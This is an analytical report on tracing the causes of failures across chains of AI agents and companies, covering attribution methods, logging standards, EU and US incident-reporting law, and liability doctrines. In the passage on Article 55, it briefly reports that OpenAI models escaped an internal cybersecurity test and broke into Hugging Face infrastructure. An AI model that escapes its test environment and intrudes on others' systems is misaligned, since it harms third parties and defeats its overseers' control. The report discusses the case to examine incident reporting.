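Experts who get no such rule often disagree. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to mark every step that had helped cause the failure in each of 289 logs. Of the steps that anyone marked, 16.2% were marked by all three experts and 56.1% by just one. In an illustration from the paper, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another thinks it is fine to start by writing code, so they see different mistakes in the same log.

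In and colleagues conclude that failures often have several valid explanations, and that earlier benchmarks made language models look worse than they are. The first conclusion is probably right, but their instructions deliberately let the experts decide what counted as a correct run, which must have increased the disagreement. The *LongRCA Bench* annotators had a definition, but two of them labelling the same run still chose the same step only 40.3% of the time. A program that matches the official label in 24.1% of cases is therefore closer to human performance than it first appears.

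### Dividing the causation

If several agents mattered, investigators can try to divide the failure among them. In the wholesaler's case, correcting the research agent added 7 successes and correcting the writer added 4. These gains can't simply serve as shares, because they add up to 11. If correcting both agents gives 9 successes, the same as correcting the research agent alone, there are only 7 extra successes to divide, and the two gains overlap, as the shares of systems A and B did in the last section.

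To handle the overlap, investigators can use the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation. They imagine making the corrections one after another, in every possible order, and average how much each correction adds.

| Order of corrections | Added by the research agent | Added by the writer |
|---|---|---|
| Research agent, then writer | 7 | 0 |
| Writer, then research agent | 3 | 4 |
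| Average | 5 | 2 |

The research agent gets 5 of the 7 extra successes (71%), and the writer gets 2 (29%). The executor gets none, assuming that correcting it makes no difference in any combination.

Shapley values are most useful when either of two errors is enough to ruin the task. Suppose two research agents both supplied outdated figures, and correcting only one leaves the number of successes at 2, while correcting both raises it to 9. Neither error is decisive, because no single correction helps, so testing one step at a time would clear both agents. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests choosing the step whose correction reduces failure most when no single correction is enough. That doesn't help here, because neither correction alone reduces failure. The Shapley value gives each agent 3.5 of the 7 extra successes.

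The main practical difficulty is the number of reruns. Three agents have 8 combinations of corrections, but 20 steps have more than a million, and each combination needs several reruns. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) therefore estimates the values from a random sample of combinations, within a fixed budget. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* notes that its validation used only two synthetic models, so it is not yet known how well this works on real systems.

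The shares also rest on a convention of their own, because the facts don't require every order of corrections to count equally. They don't measure blame either. In the wholesaler's case, the research agent has most of the causation, but it warned that its figure might be old. The writer removed that warning, which many people would consider the worse fault.

### Three bugs that looked like one, and one that looked like three

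In August 2025, users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which the company published that September, traced the problem to three separate bugs in the systems that run the models.

| Start | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| August 5 | Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Worse answers to 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, and to 16% in the worst hour on August 31 |
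| August 25 | A wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips | Occasional Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and errors in code |
| August 25–26 | New code for choosing the next word set off a hidden bug in the compiler for those chips | The most probable word sometimes dropped out of consideration, at least in Claude Haiku 3.5 |

Each bug affected different models at different rates, so the complaints contradicted one another. With the first bug, if a user's request went to the wrong server, their later requests were likely to go there too, so one person could get bad answers all day while a colleague noticed nothing. Anthropic's routine tests missed the decline, and its privacy rules limited how many conversations engineers could read. Engineers who assumed a single source would have fixed one bug, and the complaints would have continued.

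Two of the bugs each had more than one contributing cause. The routing error stayed small for more than three weeks, until a routine change on August 29 to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made it much worse. The compiler bug involved both Anthropic and Google, which develops the compiler. Anthropic had installed a workaround for a related problem in December 2024, and removed it in August because engineers believed they had fixed the cause. Someone applying the earliest-error rule would pick the flaw in the compiler, while someone asking what had changed in August would pick Anthropic's new code. Both answers are true, but Google needed the first and Anthropic needed the second.

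Customers could also reach Claude through Amazon and Google, where the second and third bugs didn't occur and the first was rare. This difference between platforms pointed to Anthropic's own servers, much as the canned tomatoes in one Texas chain's salsa pointed to the jalapeños. But if customers of an app built on Anthropic's service reported stray Thai characters, the company that made the app could have searched its own code for days without finding anything.

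A smaller incident in April 2026 was the reverse. *SiliconBench* (2026), a benchmark of programs that run language models on desktop computers, reports that three programs broke at once after an update to MLX, an Apple software library they all depended on. One reported an error while producing text, another wouldn't compile, and the third ran but returned nothing. The shared update connected these failures, as a shared supplier connects restaurants in an outbreak, but from the symptoms alone they looked like unrelated bugs. An AI agent that helps maintain the benchmark went back to the older version for one program and installed the available fixes for the others. Two of the three soon worked again.

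The same agent also investigated why a model called Qwen3 had suddenly become almost useless at a classification task, with about 92% of its answers unreadable. Ollama, the program that loaded the model, had left out the markers that show where each message begins and ends. Loading a version that included the markers solved the problem. Anyone who saw only the score would have blamed the model or its developer, Alibaba.

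## Records that would let investigators trace an AI incident

The agent that traced Qwen3's unreadable answers to Ollama could inspect both the model and the program that loaded it. When several companies run different parts of a system, investigators can trace a fault across them only if the companies' records can be matched. A food traceback works because restaurants and distributors keep invoices. AI systems need similar records of every handoff, meaning each point where one model, agent or tool passes something to another.

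| Item to record | What it tells an investigator |
|---|---|
| Which system acted, and who ran it | Whether two differently named apps share a base model |
| Its exact version, instructions and settings | Which system to test again, if it still exists |
| What it received | Whether the error had already arrived from upstream |
| What it returned | Whether it added an error of its own |
| The time | Which event came first |
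| An identifier that the neighbouring records share | Which of the next company's records belong to the same task |

Suppose a parent asks a pharmacy's chatbot how much medicine to give a child who weighs 40 pounds. The right dose is 10 mg per kilogram, or about 180 mg. The chatbot sends the number 40 to a dosing agent run by a second company. The agent treats the number as kilograms and queries a third company's model about a 40 kg child. The model returns 400 mg, and the child gets more than twice the right dose.

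| Company | What its own records contain | What it would probably conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy | "40 pounds" from the parent, "40" sent, "400 mg" returned | The dosing agent can't do arithmetic |
| Dosing company | "40" received, "40 kg" sent, "400 mg" returned | The pharmacy got the answer it asked for |
| Model company | "40 kg" received, "400 mg" returned | Nothing went wrong |

Together, the two companies' records show that the chatbot dropped the unit and the dosing agent guessed it, so the companies contributed jointly. But if the dosing agent handled 300 questions about 40 kg children that day and the companies' clocks differ by a few minutes, investigators need a shared identifier to tell which record belongs to this family. Chen and colleagues' program found the faulty step nearly twice as often with complete logs, but the researchers already had all the logs. Nugteren points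 out in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* that when several companies are involved, no single party can see everything.

### What the existing standards record

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that gives software companies a common format for recording what their programs do. It calls the record of one operation a span, and a set of linked spans a trace. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* describes how to record a single call to a model, including the type of operation and the model requested. Other conventions cover agents and the tools they call. If all three companies in the dosing example followed these conventions, their records would at least use the same labels.

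By default, the conventions leave out the text of messages, partly for privacy. A company that never changed this setting would know that its dosing agent had called a model at 2:03 pm, but not that the agent had written "kg". The conventions also keep changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in each of five successive versions, including a new name for the field that identifies the model's provider. In June 2026 the project moved the conventions to a separate repository, where they were still marked "Development" and had no official release as of August 21, according to Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*.

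The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way for AI systems to call outside tools and data sources. An accepted addition to MCP specifies where a request can carry OpenTelemetry's trace identifier, so that investigators can join the agent's records to the tool's. The dosing example lacked this link. But companies don't have to send the identifier, and a company that receives one may replace it with its own.

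In 2026, MCP also removed sessions, which had grouped a series of calls under one number (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*). Every request now carries the name of the calling software and the protocol version instead. Investigators can learn more from each call, but they depend more on the trace identifier to find related calls. *MCP got an update, and OTel got a promotion* (Dotis, 2026) reports that the project also replaced its own logging format with OpenTelemetry's. Having one shared format is better for investigators than having two, even if it is unfinished.

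Agent2Agent (A2A) standardises how agents communicate with each other, as MCP standardises how they connect to tools. Google published it in April 2025, and it now belongs to the Agentic AI Foundation, which has more than 150 supporting organisations. Version 1.0 gives each task and each conversation an identifier, and lets an authorised client list the tasks in a conversation. An investigator could use the identifiers and task list to reconstruct what the pharmacy's chatbot and the dosing agent sent each other.

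A2A would not help investigators see what happened inside the dosing agent. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* deliberately lets agents work together without sharing their "internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations". Companies probably wouldn't connect their agents to a competitor's if they had to share these. But this also means that A2A would not reveal the call to the third company's model, where "40" became "40 kg".

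Both protocols also let software describe itself. An A2A agent publishes a "card" listing its name and abilities, but without a cryptographic signature the card proves little about who runs the agent. Some researchers have therefore proposed identifiers that others can check. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) suggests giving one to each running instance of a system, such as a single chat session, and attaching information about that instance, including its past incidents. This would be more useful than one identifier per product, because it could distinguish two "ChatGPT" sessions that used different models.

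In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, in which Booth, Fisher and colleagues ask how agents could log their actions so that nobody can secretly change the record, and how to link each action to the human who authorised it. They also want to track where an agent's instructions and data came from.

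But the paper is a draft that asks for advice, and it covers only agents inside a single organisation. It leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later, although covering them would matter most for an inquiry into a chain of companies. The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a November talk on NIST's next steps. NIST does not appear to have published a finished standard since then.

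So the technical means to join the three companies' records mostly exist, but none of these standards can make the companies record the text, keep it or give it to anyone.

### What the law requires companies to report

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to report serious incidents, such as a death or serious harm to health, to a national authority. Providers must report within 15 days of learning of the incident, within 10 days if someone died, and within two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure.

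Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that most of the Act has applied since August 2, 2026, and Article 73 is not among the listed exceptions. But the rules that define high-risk systems start on December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. Until those rules start, Article 73 seems to cover no systems. Even afterwards, it will cover older systems only if their design changes significantly, except for some used by public authorities, which it will cover without such a change.

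The Commission was supposed to publish guidance on the duty by August 2025. It published a draft that September, and *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists the final version among the documents the Commission planned for 2026. The final version doesn't seem to have appeared by early December.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) defines causation much as Zhang and colleagues define a decisive error. It counts a malfunction as a cause if the harm would not, or probably would not, have happened without it. Indirect causes count too, as when an AI system misreads a scan and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment. In the dosing example, the dropped unit and the guess both pass this test, so both companies would have to report the incident if their systems were high-risk. But the test fails when either of two faults would have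 caused the harm on its own, as with the wholesaler's two outdated figures. Each provider could then truthfully say that the harm would have happened without its system.

Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, object that the draft assumes a single system behind each incident. Their example is pricing programs in Germany's fuel market, which reacted to one another until prices rose, though nobody had programmed them to coordinate. The objection is a little too strong, since the draft's causal test can implicate several systems at once. The Act also requires providers to monitor how their systems interact with others "where relevant". But the draft doesn't instruct providers to name the other systems involved or refer to another provider's report on the same event. The critics also point out that the draft gives users,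 researchers and whistleblowers no way to report an incident.

For an investigator, the most useful rule in Article 73 is that after an incident, a provider must tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. The draft's examples of such alterations include changing log files, overwriting training data and switching off monitoring tools. A similar rule would have helped in Crete, where hotels had weeks to flush their pipes before inspectors came.

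A different duty covers the most capable general-purpose models. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required their providers to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. The Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Most of the detail is in a voluntary code of practice, which asks for the chain of events, the model involved and an analysis of the root cause, including the inputs that led to the harmful output. It also asks providers to make it easier for companies that build on their models to report incidents, which makes it better suited to chains than the draft guidance. However, Gardhouse notes in *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents* that the code acknowledges the risks that arise only when agents interact, but doesn't explain how to reduce them or whether model providers are responsible.

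The Article 55 duty had a prominent test in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, consider it reportable but warn that future incidents may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required even this report. Since specialists disagree about a break-in at another company, providers will probably disagree about whether they must report less obvious harms.

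Two American states have narrower laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger, developers have 24 hours to alert an authority. The report must give the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. It does not have to include logs or mention other companies' systems. From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours.

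Both state laws are about extreme events, such as a developer losing control of a model and someone being hurt as a result. Neither would normally cover a delusion that developed over three months of conversations, or a child's wrong dose. Article 73 usually wouldn't cover the delusion either, because ordinary chatbots are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, even though the Commission's draft counts serious psychological illness as harm. In Europe, that leaves the duty that applies to the most capable models.

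### Who puts the reports together

Europe's hotel surveillance can connect two patients from different countries because both cases go into one database. No authority appears to keep a similar database of people harmed by different companies' AI systems.

The AI Office comes closest to collecting all the reports on an incident. Under the amended AI Act, it will receive reports directly from companies that built both a high-risk system and the model it runs on, with some exceptions. If an app runs on another company's model, the app's provider will normally report to a national authority, which must notify the Commission immediately. The model's provider may separately owe the AI Office a report on the same event. All these reports should therefore reach the Commission eventually, but the Act does not provide a common number to link them.

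The Commission has also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they have had, where these affected the EU, and what the companies changed afterwards, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The answers would bring together information about both companies, but only about incidents the companies have noticed.

Pooling reports would help most when apps share a model. Suppose three countries each receive one report of a wrong dose, each from a different app, and each report looks like an isolated mistake. If the pooled reports named the base model and its version, an analyst could see that all three apps used the same one. As in a traceback, the match would be weak evidence if most such apps used that model anyway. California's emergency office must publish yearly summaries from 2027, but these will be anonymised totals, so nobody will be able to use them to find such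 a link.

Public databases pool incidents across companies, mostly from news stories. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, groups the reports about one event and lists the alleged developers, deployers and victims. Each list can hold several names, so an entry can cover two chatbots or a whole chain of companies. But the lists don't show who passed what to whom. In the dosing example, an entry would name the three companies but wouldn't record that the unit was dropped.

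The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI incident as an event "or series of events" involving "one or more AI systems". This is a better starting point than the AI Act's definition, which refers to "an AI system". But the OECD's incident monitor relies on the news, so press coverage can inflate its counts, as it probably inflated the number of complaints about the breakfast cereal.

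*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) argues that public information is usually too thin to explain why an agent failed. The cause may lie in how developers built the system, in the situation it was working in, including its tools and any malicious instructions, or in errors in how it understood or planned the task. To tell these apart, investigators need logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and preferably access to it, and information about its tools, which the public rarely sees. The paper therefore separates what belongs in a report from what companies should keep and hand over on request. This division is sensible because a short report filed quickly can prompt investigators to request the longer records.

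### Objections to keeping these records

Privacy is the most serious objection. Chat logs reveal far more than a lunch receipt does, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, affairs and crimes. A law that made companies store every conversation for years would create a prime target for hackers and for anyone with a subpoena.

Companies could partly address this by keeping versions, times and identifiers for years but deleting the text after, say, 30 days, unless someone reports a harm and asks them to preserve it. This would work well for a wrong dose or a deleted database, but badly for harms that develop slowly. Austin Gordon used ChatGPT for more than two years before his death, and a 30-day rule would have destroyed nearly all the evidence. For conversations like his, it seems better to let users decide how long to keep their own history, though some families will then find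 nothing. Even without the text, the times can help investigators, for example by showing that someone wrote to a counselling chatbot at four every morning.

Shared identifiers carry a privacy risk, because if one number followed a person through every AI service, companies could combine their records of everything that person did. A new random number for each task avoids this and still lets investigators trace a task passed from one system to another. But it can't connect three chatbots that someone used separately, because no task passed between them. In those cases, investigators will still have to ask the person or the family which accounts to search, just as outbreak interviewers ask patients where they ate.

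Companies also worry about trade secrets, because an app's hidden instructions may be valuable to a competitor. The AI Act requires authorities to keep such information confidential, and lets them see source code only when they need it to check compliance and other tests have proved insufficient. For many purposes, regulators don't need to read the instructions, because a company can record a hash, a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone alters a single letter. If the hashes recorded for two incidents match, the app was almost certainly using the same instructions both times.

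The cost of storage depends on how much text the agents hand off. At 10 kilobytes per handoff, a company with a million handoffs a day would add 3.65 terabytes of records a year. If storage costs 2 cents per gigabyte a month, keeping a full year's records costs about $73 a month. Agents that resend a long document at every step could easily produce a hundred times as much text, raising the cost to $7,300 a month. A large company would hardly notice that, but a start-up might. Engineers' time probably costs more than storage. According to Greptime, an earlier OpenTelemetry format recorded every message as a separate event, which made long conversations painful to search because they produced so many events.

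The last objection is that Article 73 has providers investigate their own incidents, and few people will be convinced by a provider that clears its own product. An open letter that Uuk describes makes a similar complaint about the rules for the most capable models, under which the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. Its signatories want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the July amendments clarified the AI Office's powers to inspect companies remotely and on site, which will help if the Office has enough staff to use them.

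Hashes can also make it harder to rewrite a log. If each entry includes the hash of the one before, changing an old entry changes every later hash, so a company that gives the latest hash to an outsider each day can't secretly change earlier entries. Hashes don't reveal what the company never recorded, but investigators can check its log against those of the companies before and after it in the chain. If the pharmacy's log shows a request at 2:03 pm and the dosing company has no record of it, an investigator can start with that discrepancy.

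## Legal rules when no single source can be proved

Even with good records, investigators may be unable to tell which of several possible sources caused a harm. They can publish a probability for each, but a court has to decide who pays. Normally, a victim who can't prove which defendant caused the harm gets no compensation. Judges and legislators have made exceptions for cases involving gunshots, medicines and workplace diseases, and lawyers are now asking whether any of these exceptions fit AI incidents.

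### The ordinary test

A victim must usually prove that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's act or defective product. American and English civil courts require a probability above 50% that this is true. The definition of a decisive error uses the same but-for test, which fails in two situations.

In one kind of case, two faults are each enough to cause the harm, like the wholesaler's two outdated figures, so neither passes the but-for test. Lawyers can deal with this by changing the definition of a cause. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) suggests the NESS test, which defines a cause as a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. Either outdated figure, together with the normal working of the system, is sufficient to ruin the order, and that set is not sufficient without the figure, so both figures count as causes. The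 test resembles Rothman's pies, and it identifies *a* cause without determining which cause was the most important.

In the other situation, only one source caused the harm, and nobody knows which. The problem is a lack of evidence, so a better definition of causation doesn't help.

Suppose someone used chatbot A, then B, then C, and suffered $1 million in harm. Investigators estimate a 50% probability that A was the source, 30% for B and 20% for C. All three companies were careless, and exactly one of their chatbots caused the harm. Under the ordinary test the victim gets nothing, because none of the chatbots is more likely than not to be the source. If a new log raised A's probability to 51%, A's company would have to pay the whole $1 million.

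This jump in liability looks worse when there are many victims. If there are 100 such people and a 50% chance that A caused each person's harm, the three companies pay nothing for $100 million of harm. If the chance is 51%, A pays the full $100 million, although it probably caused only about $51 million of the harm.

### Two hunters

In November 1945 Charles Summers went quail hunting in California with Harold Tice and Ernest Simonson. When a bird flew up, Tice and Simonson both fired in Summers's direction, and pellets hit him in the eye and lip. The two men had used the same kind of gun and shot, so Summers couldn't prove whose pellet had injured his eye.

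In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), the California Supreme Court held both defendants liable. If every defendant was negligent and one of them must have caused the harm, each must prove that he didn't cause it. Those who can't are jointly and severally liable, meaning the victim can collect the full amount from any of them. Whoever pays can then seek a contribution from the others.

The court thought it unfair for two careless hunters to escape liability because their victim couldn't prove which of them had caused the injury. It also reasoned that defendants usually know more than the victim about what happened. That was hardly true of the hunters, but the argument is much stronger against AI companies because they hold the logs.

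When the three chatbots are not equally likely to be the source, Company C could argue that it has met its burden because there is an 80% chance that its chatbot wasn't the source. Company B could make the same argument with a 70% chance. If the court agreed, Company A would pay everything. But if the three companies were equally suspect, each would be 67% likely to be innocent, and the same argument would let all of them escape liability, which would defeat the purpose of the rule. A court would therefore probably require specific evidence of innocence, such as a log showing that the chatbot never discussed the subject.

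If no company can clear itself, the victim can collect the full $1 million from any of the three. Suppose the companies then divide the bill by the probability that each caused the harm, so that A pays $500,000, B $300,000 and C $200,000. (Some courts would divide it equally or by fault.) If A is insolvent, B and C have to cover its share. They split the total three to two, so B pays $600,000 and C pays $400,000, even though C probably did not cause the harm.

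California has limited this rule since 1986. Defendants generally remain jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills, but each pays only its own share of non-economic losses such as pain. If $600,000 of the damages were non-economic and A was insolvent, the victim would lose A's half of that, $300,000, and receive $700,000.

### Market shares

Judith Sindell developed a bladder tumour, which she blamed on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES, and she couldn't find out which one had made her mother's pills.

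The California Supreme Court refused to apply the hunters' rule in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Only a handful of the 200 companies that made the drug DES were in court, so possibly none of the defendants had made the pills the plaintiff's mother took. The court allowed the plaintiff to sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES that her mother might have taken. Each company would pay a share of the damages equal to its market share, unless it could prove that it hadn't made the pills. In 1988 the same court ruled that no company has to cover another's share.

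If the three chatbot companies also had market shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, they would pay $500,000, $300,000 and $200,000. But if A had 80% of the market, B 15% and C 5%, they would pay $800,000, $150,000 and $50,000, whatever the evidence showed about this victim. Market share worked for DES because the companies made the drug to the same formula, so a company that sold twice as many pills probably did about twice as much harm. Chatbots differ in how they respond to a delusional user, and victims usually know which ones they used.

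It would make more sense to keep separate shares but base them on the probabilities. With 100 victims like ours, A would pay $50 million in total, B $30 million and C $20 million, which is about what each had caused. No other rule here charges the companies so accurately. But in every case two of the three companies pay for a harm they didn't cause, which some judges will find hard to accept. The shares also depend on the probabilities, which nobody can yet estimate well for slow harms such as delusions.

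### Asbestos at several employers

*Fairchild v. Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002) combined the claims of three men who developed mesothelioma after breathing in asbestos while working for more than one employer. Mesothelioma is a cancer that usually appears decades after the exposure. Doctors could not tell which employer's fibres had started it, or even whether one fibre or many were responsible. Under the ordinary test, a man with two careless employers would lose against both, even though he would have won if he'd had only one.

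The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ruled that it was enough for each employer to have wrongly and materially increased the risk. In *Barker v. Corus* (2006), the court added that each employer should pay only in proportion to the risk it had created. Parliament reversed that rule within three months, but only for mesothelioma, for which each employer is again liable for the full amount. An English court that extended the exception to chatbots would therefore probably start from *Barker* and divide the damages. If the probabilities reflect how much risk each chatbot created, the three companies would again pay $500,000, $300,000 and $200,000.

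The exception would be difficult to invoke. In *Wilsher v. Essex Area Health Authority* (1988), a hospital had given a premature baby too much oxygen, and he went nearly blind. The excess oxygen was one possible cause, but so were several complications common in premature babies. The House of Lords refused to hold the hospital liable without proof that the oxygen had caused his loss of sight, and it did not overrule that decision in *Fairchild*.

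If three chatbots all encouraged the same delusion, the case might be close enough to one involving three employers' asbestos for the same rule to apply. If the possible causes are a chatbot, a lost job and a family history of psychosis, the case looks much more like *Wilsher*, where the possible causes were of different kinds. Many real cases will be like *Wilsher*, and the three-chatbot example avoids that problem by assuming that one of the chatbots must have been the source.

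### Charging the last employer on purpose

Many American workers' compensation systems use the last injurious exposure rule, which seems to repeat the mistake of blaming an illness on the last meal. If a worker develops a disease after working for several employers, the last employer whose workplace could have caused or worsened it pays all the compensation.

A federal appeals court adopted the rule for shipyard and harbour workers in *Travelers Insurance Co. v. Cardillo* (1955), which concerned hearing loss from years of industrial noise. The last employer to expose the worker to harmful noise before he became aware of the disease had to pay the full award. The court recognised that this could be unfair to that employer, but dividing each award among all the worker's employers would have caused long delays, and the law was meant to get injured workers paid quickly.

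In the example, C pays $1 million, even though it is the least likely source. It doesn't matter whether A or B is solvent, but if C is insolvent, the victim gets nothing unless an insurer or public fund pays. In workers' compensation, an insurer or fund usually does pay, because employers have to buy insurance or prove that they can pay, but chatbot companies have no such obligation.

| Rule | A pays | B pays | C pays | Victim gets if A is insolvent | Victim gets if C is insolvent |
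|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| *Summers* | $500,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 | $1 million | $1 million |
| *Sindell* | $500,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 | $500,000 | $800,000 |
| *Fairchild*, after *Barker* | $500,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 | $500,000 | $800,000 |
| Last injurious exposure | $0 | $0 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |

The table assumes that no company can clear itself, that market shares and shares of the risk match the probabilities, and that under *Summers* the companies divide the bill in the same proportions.

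A judge who applies the last exposure rule may know that an earlier employer was the more likely cause, but charges the last one because somebody has to pay soon. This differs from the sandwich buyer's mistake, which was a false belief about what caused the illness. Compensation payments made under the rule can mislead people who later treat them as evidence of what caused the harm. A regulator who ranked workplaces by compensation paid would send inspectors to the employers where workers ended their careers, and might never visit the one whose machines had deafened them.

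The rule is also fairer to employers than to chatbot companies. An employer pays for some diseases it didn't cause and avoids paying for others it did, which may roughly balance out over many years. Chatbot companies' payments wouldn't balance out if distressed people tend to end up at the same chatbot because the others have refused to talk to them. If C were last for all 100 victims, it would pay $100 million for $20 million of harm. The rule would also give every company a reason to turn away anyone who seemed unwell, to avoid being the last one they talked to.

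### What AB 316 leaves open

California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added section 1714.46 to the California Civil Code, effective January 1, 2026. Under this section, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

They can still dispute causation and foreseeability. They can also present evidence that other people or companies were at fault, according to the policy-tracking site PolicyRisk. So company A can't argue that its chatbot acted by itself, but it can argue that B's chatbot caused the harm, and B and C can make the same argument about the others. The law removes an excuse but doesn't make it easier to prove which chatbot was responsible, so the victim in the example would still need *Summers* or a similar rule.

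### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive helps victims more. Member states must put it into national law by December 9, 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. A chatbot released by then stays under the 1985 rules unless a later change is substantial enough to make it legally a new product.

Under the directive, software, including AI systems, is a product. The victim has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless. Damage includes medically recognised harm to mental health. The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the finished product if the product's maker had control over including the component. A company that sells a faulty base model to an app maker could therefore have to pay. Developers who give software away outside any commercial activity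 are exempt. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can collect all of it from any one of them.

A victim who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage. If the case is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the victim may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

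Suppose that all three chatbots had the same defect, a tendency to encourage delusions, and that the victim became delusional. A court could presume causation against all three companies, and whether each could rebut the presumption would depend on how much proof national law requires. If "more likely than not" is enough, B and C might succeed, with their 70% and 80% chances of innocence. A could not, because its chance is exactly 50%, and it would pay the full $1 million. Under the ordinary test, the victim's claim against A failed because of the same 50%. Many continental courts require something closer to certainty, so all three companies might fail to rebut the presumption there and be jointly liable, much like the hunters. The directive does not settle which result is right, so national courts may well disagree.

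If a liable company is insolvent, the directive allows member states to compensate victims from a public or industry scheme, but it doesn't oblige them to create one.

### Google's role in *Garcia*

The best-known American ruling on who is liable in a chain of AI companies concerns Character.AI, an app where people talk to chatbots that play characters. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had used the app for ten months, died by suicide in February 2024. According to her complaint, his therapist didn't know about the app and attributed his problems to social media. If that is accurate, the therapist identified the wrong source because the app wasn't among the candidates the therapist could consider.

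Garcia sued Character Technologies, which developed the app, along with its two founders and Google, where the founders had previously built a language model called LaMDA. In its *Order* (2025), issued on May 21, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed most of the case to proceed, including the claims against Google. At this stage the court had to assume the complaint was true, so it decided only that Google *could* be liable if Garcia proved her allegations.

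Garcia had two theories about Google. The first was that Google had made a component of the app. A component maker is liable if its part was defective and caused the harm, or if it substantially participated in building the part into a product that became defective as a result. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and that the app could not have existed without the specialised chips and cloud services Google supplied. The court found these allegations sufficient. If Character Technologies had only used technology similar to what Google had published, that would not have been enough.

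Her second theory was that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. Aiding and abetting requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help. The court pointed to the allegation that Google's researchers had warned that users might read too much meaning into a chatbot's words. It also noted that Google had allegedly tailored its services to this one customer, unlike a social network that is open to everybody.

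Google disagreed. In Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, a spokesperson said the two companies were "entirely separate" and that Google had not created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it." The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, worries that the reasoning could make any company that supplies a model strictly liable for whatever others build with it. Model makers might then stop letting outside developers use their models. His worry is reasonable but somewhat overstated. A supplier would fit neither route to component liability if its model was sound and it took no part in building the app. A supplier of a defective model would fit one of them, but car-part manufacturers have long operated under that rule.

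No jury tested the allegations. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Google and Character.AI were settling lawsuits brought by families. The ruling remains one trial court's view of what a plaintiff must allege, and it doesn't establish that Google contributed to the death.

### When the app's developer goes bankrupt

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), a company post reproducing a court-approved notice, confirms the date and gives the case number, 26-11603. The company had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement." Lawsuits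 were only part of the problem, since the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month as of August.

In December a company called Smirks and Pangs won the platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, and Disney won a licence and some other assets for $20 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The court has scheduled a hearing on both sales for December 7 and 8.

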